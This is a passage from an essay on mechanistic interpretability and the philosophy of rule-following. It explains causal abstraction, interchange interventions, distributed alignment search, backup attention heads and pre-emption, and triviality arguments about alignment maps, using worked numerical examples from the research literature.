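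A rough rule may be good enough for a single answer, but it is less likely to be enough for the long chains of inference that concerned Fodor and Pylyshyn. If a network draws each inference about what is slower than what correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Transitivity could therefore guide nearly every step of the network's reasoning, and the network would still make a mistake in most arguments of that length.

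## Testing a rule by changing internal states

Editing a network's weights can make it reach a new answer by a route that the original network never used. Another kind of test leaves the weights alone and changes one internal state during a single run. Suppose a rule adds two numbers and then adds a third. If the rule guides the network, some internal state carries the subtotal, and changing that state should change the output as the rule requires. For example, raising the subtotal by five should raise the answer by five.

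This criterion is counterfactual, because it concerns what the output would have been if the state had been different. Whatever changes the state must not also affect the output by some other path. James Woodward made intervention central to explaining what causes are, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and in later work. Roughly, an intervention changes one thing from outside and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that thing. Moving a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the needle, and it does not bring rain. A fall in air pressure also moves the needle, but it is not an intervention on the needle with respect to rain, because it brings the rain directly. Some older theories of causation appealed to what a free agent could bring about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a less adequate basis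 than intervention.

An experimenter can intervene on a single activation by setting it to a chosen value and letting the later layers compute as usual. Changing the prompt is a poor way to test any one activation because it alters many at once.

### Finding, removing and replacing a value

Consider a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hidden unit holds a + b, a second holds c, and a third holds b + c. The output is the sum of the first two units, and the weight from the third to the output is zero.

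Investigators usually decode a value with a probe, a simple model that learns to read the value off the activations. A probe can decode b + c from this network perfectly, but the b + c unit has no effect on the output, so the probe shows only that the value is present. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network they built so that a probe finds information the network does not use.

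Ablation removes a state's value by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output gets worse, the state matters. This is weak evidence about what the state carries, however, since a network may fail in much the same way after losing any of several things it needs. The replacement value can also cause problems, because it may be one that no input produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions a pair of units whose activations always lie on a circle but average to its centre.

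The experimenter can instead replace the state with the value it takes on another input. The network really produces that value, and the rule predicts exactly what should happen next. The new value may still form an unnatural combination with the activations around it, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

### A rule as a causal model

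Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a general method based on replacing internal states. The investigator first writes the rule as a causal model, a set of variables with a formula for each. For the rule that adds a and b first and then adds c, the inputs are a, b and c, the intermediate variable is S = a + b, and the output is S + c.

The investigator then proposes an alignment map. It assigns each variable to a location in the network, such as a group of units in one layer, and matches activations there to values of the variable.

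The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activation at the location assigned to S. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, replaces the activation at that location with the recorded one, and lets the network finish. The experimenter makes the same swap in the rule by calculating S from the source and everything else from the base. If the network and the rule give the same output for every possible interchange intervention, on every intermediate variable, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map.

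Real networks seldom match a rule perfectly, so researchers report the interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = pairs on which the network and the rule agree after the swap / all pairs tested

When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test only checks whether the rule fits the network's ordinary output. With 1,000 inputs, there are a million possible pairs, and only 1,000 of them match an input with itself. The other 999,000 test whether the rule correctly predicts the output after a swap between different inputs, which cannot be determined from ordinary outputs.

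### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose one network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing a + b, and another does so by first computing b + c. Both always give the right total, so either rule fits the outputs of both networks. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), with a total of 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 7), with a total of 16.

Under the a + b rule, the source's subtotal is 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's last number gives 9 + 3 = 12. Under the b + c rule, the source's subtotal is 5 + 7 = 12, and adding the base's first number gives 12 + 1 = 13. So an experimenter who swaps the subtotal expects 12 from a network that uses the a + b rule and 13 from one that uses the b + c rule.

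The source has to be chosen carefully, because some sources give the same result whichever two numbers the network adds first. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the swap with (4, 5, 6), where each number is three more than in the base, so replacing any two of the base's numbers adds six to the total.

| Numbers added first | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
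| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Such coincidences matter little over many pairs. If every number is drawn at random from 1 to 10, the a + b and b + c rules predict the same result for only 6.7% of pairs. The b + c rule would therefore have an interchange accuracy of 6.7% at a location that carries a + b, even though it fits every ordinary output.

Quine's two ways of grouping the sentence ABC differ in the same way, and he could not see what would make one of them right for native speakers. For the networks, the answer is clear, because saying that the a + b rule guides a network implies that the network has a state whose replacement would turn 6 into 12 in this example. That disposition has an observable result, as Quine wanted, and it gives the two rules different content. It also helps with his question of which dispositions should count, because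 the rule specifies the relevant change.

A state that passes such tests across many inputs is a good candidate for what Davies calls a causal common factor. But the result depends on the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can let rival rules pass too.

### Finding a direction

In the example, one unit represented the subtotal and nothing else. In a distributed representation, the subtotal is spread across several units that also represent other things, so swapping whole units would move other information along with the subtotal or move only part of it.

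Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. With inputs p and q, its hidden units compute:

- unit 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- unit 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. It is right for all four possible inputs. The proposed rule stores p and q separately and outputs "true" if both are 1.

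With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the stored value of p should change the output to "true". An experimenter who assumes that unit 1 stores p changes that unit's activation from −0.34 to 0.60. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false" and the rule fails the test.

But p is there, in a combination of both units. Multiplying unit 1 by 0.94 and unit 2 by 0.34 and adding the products gives exactly p. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, p is the point's position along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The experimenter can change this position and leave the rest alone:

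new activations = base activations + (source position − base position) × direction

In this case, that gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (1 − 0) × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The network now computes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08 and outputs "true", as the rule requires.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It starts with arbitrary directions, performs many interchange interventions, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the rule's predictions. It then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce this error, and repeats. This resembles ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed. The investigator chooses the layer and the number of directions for each variable, and should check the result on input pairs that the search did not use.

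Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. One rule checks each pair and then compares the two results. Another carries the first object forward and does all the comparing in the final step. Both rules always give the right answer. The search found directions with an interchange accuracy of 100% for the rule that checks each pair, but at most 55% for the rule that carries the first object forward, where guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers searched only among groups of whole units, the best score for the rule that checks each pair was 60%. With that search alone, they could easily have rejected a correct rule because they had looked for its variables in the wrong form. These scores come from the pairs used in the search, so they are more useful for comparing the rules than for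 estimating success on new pairs.

A perfect score can also mislead. In a second experiment, the researchers used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The researchers found directions that passed every test for the relation between the two words, but they could split these directions almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network represented the two words separately at that point, and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them.

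The three-number test has the same weakness, because a location that stores a and b separately also gives 12 after the swap. To check for this, the experimenter can try to replace a alone. If swapping part of the location gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the network has not yet merged a and b into a sum. The network that compared pairs of objects passed a similar check, because the researchers could not extract the first object from the state that recorded whether its pair matched.

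### Addition inside GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number experiment on a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used distributed alignment search at each layer to look for representations of single numbers, each of the three possible subtotals, and the total.

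Up to layer 4 of GPT-2, Pîslar and colleagues could swap a, b and c individually with high accuracy, so the model had not yet added them. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, the a + b rule did better than the b + c and a + c rules, but it was only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a + b did better because of the order of the text. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it processes b it can use a but not yet c.

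The total had perfect interchange accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. This was to be expected, because swapping everything that affects the answer will always produce the source's answer, whatever procedure the network uses. A rule with no intermediate steps describes so little of what happens inside the network that this test cannot refute it.

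Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The researchers therefore combine several rules, each applying to some of the inputs, and allow some inputs to have no intermediate step. The combined rule becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs. On this account, GPT-2 adds a and b first for some sums but not others, even though its answers are always correct.

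A more recent test produced much lower scores. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry in four-digit addition, using two versions of a model from different stages of training. In 1234 + 4321 = 5555, nothing carries into the tens column. If the experimenters swap in the carry from 2618 + 1147, where 8 + 7 = 15, the tens digit should rise by one and the answer should become 5565. They chose pairs of problems for which the swap should change only one digit.

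Although the search could use many directions at once, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer for only 1.6% of held-out problems in one version and 12.5% in the other. Even on the problems used to select the intervention, the rates were 3.1% and 9.4%. This is evidence against a carry that can be moved in this way at the chosen location. The models might still store a carry elsewhere or in a form that the search cannot find.

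The same method can test a rule extracted from a model's outputs. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) fits a simple model to language models' judgements about quantities. It then uses distributed alignment search to test whether the differences in number and unit in the simple model are also represented inside the language models and affect their judgements, and reports that they are. TREPAN did not include this step, and its decision trees only had to agree with the network's labels.

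### When another component takes over

The simple counterfactual test has a serious difficulty. If a network gives the same output after an experimenter removes a state, that state may still have contributed to the original output, because another component may have compensated for its removal.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, excludes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They traced this procedure to 26 attention heads. Three of these, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

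Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the model's score for "John" as the next word from its score for "Mary". Removing all three name movers reduced this gap by only 5%, though the researchers had expected it to collapse, because other heads were now supplying the name. They called the eight with the strongest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

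Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late MLP stages, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

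McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the component is removed and all other components keep their original values. The total effect also includes later components' responses to the removal. An ordinary removal experiment measures the total effect, which can be small even when the direct effect is large.

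They illustrate this with a simple formula. A main component x normally copies the input u. A backup adds nothing if x equals u and adds u otherwise. The output is x plus the backup's contribution. The table shows what happens when u is 5.

| Change | Main component | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove the main component | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Replace its value with 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
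| Remove it and hold the backup at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace its value with 8 and hold the backup at 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Removing the main component does not change the output, even though that component produced all of it. Replacing the component's value does change the output, so replacement here reveals an influence that removal hides. But the output becomes 13, when it should be 8 under the rule that the output copies x. Backups can therefore also lower the interchange accuracy of a correct rule.

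### Suzy, Billy and pre-emption

Philosophers of causation call this problem pre-emption. In the standard example, which Mueller applies to neural networks, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

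A backup that acts only when the main component fails is more like a Billy who holds on to his rock when he sees Suzy throw. The philosopher David Lewis's version of the counterfactual theory, which is the best known, can handle this case. He held that one event causes another if the second depends on the first, either directly or through a chain of dependence. Once Billy has decided not to throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, and that depends on her throw.

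Lewis later proposed that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a heavier rock in Billy's hand would have made no difference. An interchange intervention resembles this test because it changes what a component contributes rather than removing the contribution.

Mueller distinguishes pre-emption from overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and either would be enough. If two rocks hit a bottle together, the bottle would have broken even if only one had been thrown, and neither rock pre-empted the other. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, where the contributions of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect.

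### How to expose a backup

One remedy is to remove the main component while holding the suspected backups at the activations they had in the intact network, so that they can't respond. The last two rows of the table show this. It is like asking what would have happened without Suzy's throw if Billy's hands had been tied. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, which allows some facts to be held fixed in this way, could help assign responsibility among components.

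In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the name movers. Removing the three heads reduced the gap between the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the eight known backups at their original activations, the gap fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was about 0.85, three times the drop from removing the three heads alone.

To hold the backups fixed, researchers must know where they are. For every head outside the main components, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing it from the intact model, then again with the main components already removed. A head whose removal matters much more the second time is probably a backup. Given one known backup and one other head chosen at random, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets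 of three heads caused similar damage but did not reveal the same backups, so the method was not just detecting a general response to damage.

Researchers can also use this kind of search to check an explanation they already have. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies connections that distinguish living from non-living things, removes them, and searches again with the same procedure. It finds almost no replacement in any of four models. That makes a compact backup unlikely, but the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

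Wang and colleagues propose a more demanding standard called completeness. If an explanation includes every component that matters, removing any selection of those components should have the same effect on the explained part alone as on the whole model. Their 26 heads allow about 67 million selections, too many to test. They found no serious problem with random selections, but when they searched for bad cases, they found selections for which the explained part and the whole model differed by up to 87% of the original gap. Their explanation was therefore incomplete, even though the heads they had identified reproduced 87% of the model's normal performance.

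Mueller adds that experimenters should activate components as well as remove them. A backup component that does nothing in the intact network may still produce the behaviour when switched on. This result would show that the component can produce the behaviour, but the experimenter would still have to check whether it did so in the original run.

### Dormant backups or constant counterweights

The comparison with Billy assumes that a backup is inactive until the main component fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the components that seem to become active were already active in the intact network, where they opposed the main component, and that removing the main component releases that opposition.

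They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much certain later components contributed to the answer. A dormant backup should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough, then switch on. A component that constantly opposes the signal should instead change in proportion:

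contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength

Signal strength is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when the signal is reversed, meaning it has the value for the opposite answer. If the component has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −2, it contributes −1 in the intact network, 1 when the signal is removed, and 3 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the first two cases would see the contribution go from −1 to 1 and might think a backup had switched on.

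Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 showed a reliable slope of this kind, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the task with Mary and John. Seven of them fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues measured the backup name movers already contributing 0.57 to the gap before any removal and 1.68 afterwards, although they describe these heads as dormant.

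The evidence for constant counterweights is good in these cases, but the main experiments cover only one task, which has a one-word answer. The backup and counterweight accounts agree that simply removing an important component can make it look unimportant. They disagree about whether the component that compensates was already affecting the output before the removal. A truly dormant backup does not affect the network's ordinary output, so a rule can omit it and still describe what guides the network. A counterweight helps determine every answer, so a rule that omits it describes only part of the process.

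## Why internal tests may not single out one rule

An interchange intervention tests a rule only through an alignment map, which someone has to choose. That choice can affect which rules pass, even in the small network from the last section, which adds its first two hidden units, a + b and c, and ignores its third, b + c. With a suitable map, the b + c rule passes every interchange intervention, just as the a + b rule does, even though it seems obvious that the a + b rule guides the network.

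The map assigns b + c to the third unit. It also has to specify what stays fixed when b + c changes, and this map keeps a and c fixed. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 3 and 5, and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 7), the third unit holds 12, so the swap raises b + c by 7. Since a and c are fixed, a + b must also rise by 7, so the experimenter adds 7 to the first unit too. The units then hold 10, 3 and 12, and the output is 13, as the b + c rule predicts.

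The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so both rules have an interchange accuracy of 100%. The map lets the experimenter read a number from a unit that does not affect the output and write the change into a unit that does. Just as Quine's two grammars agreed on every sentence, these two rules agree with the network on every swap, each under its own map.

### A rock that runs a program

Philosophers had already found that a free choice of map can make a claim about computation trivial. Hilary Putnam was a principal founder of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its role in a system's computation. As *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts, he rejected this view in *Representation and Reality* (1988), whose appendix argues that ordinary physical objects carry out every computation.

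Suppose a program cycles through three states, A, B and C. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so over six minutes it passes through six different conditions. If we call the first and fourth "A", the second and fifth "B", and the third and sixth "C", then under this description the rock has run the program twice. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes John Searle's similar view that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, some description of the object makes it an implementation of the program.

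Putnam concluded that functionalism, if correct, would imply behaviourism. If anything with the right outputs also has every internal organisation that could produce them, then saying that it has a particular one adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

However, the description of the rock covers only what actually happened. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes a machine that stays in its current state while a brake is on and otherwise moves to the next. Anyone who knows in advance when the brake will be on can match the machine's states to the rock's. But that matching doesn't determine what the rock would have done if someone had applied the brake a minute earlier. David Chalmers replied to Putnam that an implementation must support such counterfactuals. He also required the parts of the computation's state to correspond to separate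 parts of the physical system, with the same causal relations between them.

According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Putnam argued that one can map even a program's counterfactuals onto a rock, if a state can be any list of physical conditions joined by "or". *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that nothing in the rock updates the program's variables in a lawful way, so no intervention on the rock corresponds to an intervention on the program. This is a good answer for rocks but is less helpful for neural networks, which do respond lawfully when an experimenter changes their activations.

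### Maps that make any rule pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for networks. If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task passes the interchange test for any rule that performs the same task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that in every layer, each output has some setting of the activations that would produce it. The network also needs enough layers and units to fit the rule's steps in order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it applies to accounts that already include causes and counterfactuals.

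In rough outline, a complicated enough map can carry out the rule's computation itself. It can work out the value of the rule's variable from a layer's activations, because the layer keeps all the information about the input. It can also turn a swapped value back into activations that make the later layers give the answer the rule requires, because every output can be produced by some set of activations.

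The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some. They trained a second neural network to serve as the map, of a kind that can run backwards to convert changed values back into activations. They began with the earlier task about two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the rule that checks each pair first did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, but with the more flexible maps it did almost perfectly in every layer. It scored over 80% even in an untrained network with random weights. The rule that carries the first object forward did no better than guessing, but Sutter and colleagues think this was because their maps were too small.

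They then tested whether Pythia, a family of language models, does the task with Mary and John by finding the repeated name and outputting the other. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The flexible maps nevertheless achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to manage the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, including the start. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and came near a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

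### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for the researchers to search for every explanation that meets a given standard. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each. Like the counting and comparing networks, it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still perform the task when everything else is removed. They then labelled the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", in every way that agreed with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate rules and looking for places in the network where each passed every interchange intervention. They found 159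 such placements, with at least one for each rule.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks.

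These totals exaggerate the number of rival rules, since a rule found in two places counts twice. It is also easier for a labelling to match the activations than to pass an interchange test. In the counting network, for example, the first hidden unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2. If anything above zero counts as "on", the unit is an "or" gate. If only 1 counts as "on", the unit holds the final answer. Both labellings match the activations on all four inputs. Suppose an experimenter then runs the network on (1, 1) and replaces the unit's activation of 2 with the 1 it has on (1, 0). Under the second labelling the output should become 1, but it becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Under the "or" labelling the output should stay at 0, which is right if anything up to zero counts as 0. Many of the 45,500 labelled circuits might fail a test like this. The more serious result is that two different rules passed such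 tests perfectly in one network.

More recent work suggests that the problem also occurs in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds several circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high.

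Internal tests can still distinguish networks that behave identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were right every time. The study used interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set in each network that carried the answer at least nine times in ten. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

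### A pathway that opens only during the test

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which turns the coordinate axes without stretching them, so the experimenter has to read and change a value along the same directions. This rules out the trick with the three-unit network, where no rotation lets the b + c rule pass every swap. But rotations can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies a number x.

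A small network that copies its input, x, to its output has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit therefore has no effect, and the second could have one but is always zero. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and replaces part of its activations with those from a run on 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the two units. They now hold 3 and 2, the third unit still holds 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This result can make it look as if the network copies numbers through the first two units, when it normally copies them through the third. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

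They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They looked for a signal that records which name comes first, searching first in an MLP stage that, according to earlier work, contributed little to the task, and then in the running total that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names, and how often the model then chose the wrong name, which was the aim.

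| What the experimenters swapped | Reduction in gap | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP stage | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP stage | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP stage greatly changed the gap, while swapping the whole stage slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that the next set of weights ignores. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap opened a pathway the model does not normally use. They think this could also explain why editing a fact sometimes works in layers that do not seem to store it.

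Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test from the table's third row to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the normal route. Removing the disconnected part of that direction lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so by this test the normal route would be an illusion too. They also consider 4.2% a failure to find the signal rather than a misleading success. In another experiment, about facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would be unlikely to work for any others.

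The reply shows that a disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction, but it answers the comparison between the first two rows less well. If the MLP stage normally passed on the order of the names, swapping the whole stage should have helped, unless another part of the stage cancels the signal. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but implausible, because it would have to occur in very many MLP stages.

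Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a rule that no competent model of English follows: use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Their map was a rotation followed by a free linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In a one-billion-weight Pythia model, swapping the subject's gender under this map strongly shifted its preference between singular and plural verbs, even on held-out sentences.

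They then used such a map to look for the carry in two-digit addition, in a version of the language model Llama. The model normally completes 27 + 64 with 91. Since 18 + 11 has no carry, swapping in its carry value should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry that behaved this way, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well on held-out problems. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions the map used, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the carry information to change the answer by numbers other than ten.

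So the map seems to have linked two unrelated directions, one that shows whether there is a carry and one that changes the answer. The map for the b + c rule does the same in the three-unit network. The model could still use a carry stored in some other form, and a backup could have hidden the effect of the removal.

### Reasons for restricting the map

**Linear maps.** Many researchers allow only linear maps, partly because they are easy to work with. A better reason is that each layer starts by applying a linear map to the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately use any quantity that a linear map can extract. If only an eight-layer map can extract a quantity, the map may be computing it from scratch, and the network may have no way of using it.

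This is a reason to prefer simple maps, but it does not show that every operative variable is linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, although in 2025 they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) offers a mathematical justification for linear maps: if hidden variables have linear effects, and some further conditions hold, each variable is fixed except for its scale and zero point, much as a temperature may be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But this argument already assumes linear effects. In the 2025 experiments, linear maps reflected what the models had learned more closely than flexible maps did, yet Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot turn this into a formal argument. The false rules about b + c and the subject's gender also both passed with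 linear maps.

**Held-out inputs.** A rule covers untested cases, so a claim that it guides a network should hold for those cases too. In one of the 2025 experiments, a flexible map did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training sentences, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider generalisation the main reason to care which map one uses. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would cope with new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A map provides little evidence about the network if it fails on new inputs, but it may still be misleading if it succeeds. The gender map passed on held-out sentences, and the b + c map works for every possible input.

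**Untrained networks.** A network with random weights has not learned a rule, so a map's success on it indicates how much the map can supply on its own. The eight-layer map scored about 100% on the largest Pythia model both before and after training, so its score on the trained model is not evidence that the model learned anything. Linear maps pass this check much better. But comparison with an untrained model is unlikely to expose a false carry. A trained model has information about carries and ways of changing the tens digit, whether or not it connects them, and an untrained model probably lacks both. A better control in such cases is a rule that the trained network clearly doesn't follow, like the one about gender. If that rule passes as easily as the proposed one, passing is weak evidence that the network follows the proposed rule.

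Rules that agree on the right answers may predict different mistakes. Suppose a network that adds a, b and c stores a + b in a unit that can't go above 15. Given 9, 8 and 1, it outputs 15 + 1 = 16 instead of 18. Once we know the limit, the rule that adds a and b first explains this error. Under the rule that adds b and c first, the subtotal is only 9, so the network should have answered correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a similar case, in which two different objects put a network into the state it normally has for identical ones, and it then gives the wrong label. An experimenter can check such an explanation by correcting the state and seeing whether the answer becomes right.

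However, accurate networks make few errors, and anyone can add an exception to a failed rule. For example, "Add b and c, then add a, then subtract any amount by which a + b exceeds 15" also predicts the error. This rule seems needlessly complicated, and Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason beyond convenience to prefer simpler ones. Training seems to favour compact solutions, so a simple rule may be more likely to resemble what the network learned, though its simplicity doesn't prove that it does.

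Removing units provides a further check, and it settles the three-unit example. Deleting the third unit leaves every output unchanged. The remaining units hold only a + b and c, so no map from them can recover b + c. The network therefore doesn't need b + c to produce its answers, and the b + c rule doesn't guide it, even though that rule has perfect interchange accuracy.

### Several true descriptions or no fact at all

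Two rules that pass the same tests can both be true of one network if one just gives more detail than the other, as with "it adds three numbers" and "it adds a and b, then c". But some rules differ in more than detail. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same kind and at the same level of detail. The a + b and b + c rules are also equally detailed, and they disagree about which subtotal the network uses. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that the different circuits it obtained by defensible methods are not functionally interchangeable.

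Other rival explanations may differ only in how they divide up the same process. Physicists can describe a moving body with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could be similar. Wu and colleagues note that the copying network can also be described in more than one way, because linear algebra gives no reason to treat one set of axes as the correct one.

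A more radical response is that there is no fact about which rule guides a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard move towards this view, since they are inclined to accept that a network implements every rule for its task if any map is allowed. Which of these rules *explains* the network's behaviour then depends on what one wants to know, such as how it will handle new inputs or how further training will change it. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network.

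The theorem alone only weakly supports the radical view, because it relies on maps that can compute the rule themselves. The deletion test also reveals a difference between the a + b and b + c rules that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. If two rules implied the same results for every deletion, replacement and error, it would be much harder to identify a fact that could favour one of them, and Quine's doubt would seem justified.

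A network can also be guided by more than one rule. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One part adds a and b first, a separate part adds b and c first, and the output is the average of their totals. Removing either part would halve the output, so both rules guide the network.

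## Addition: the same answers by different procedures

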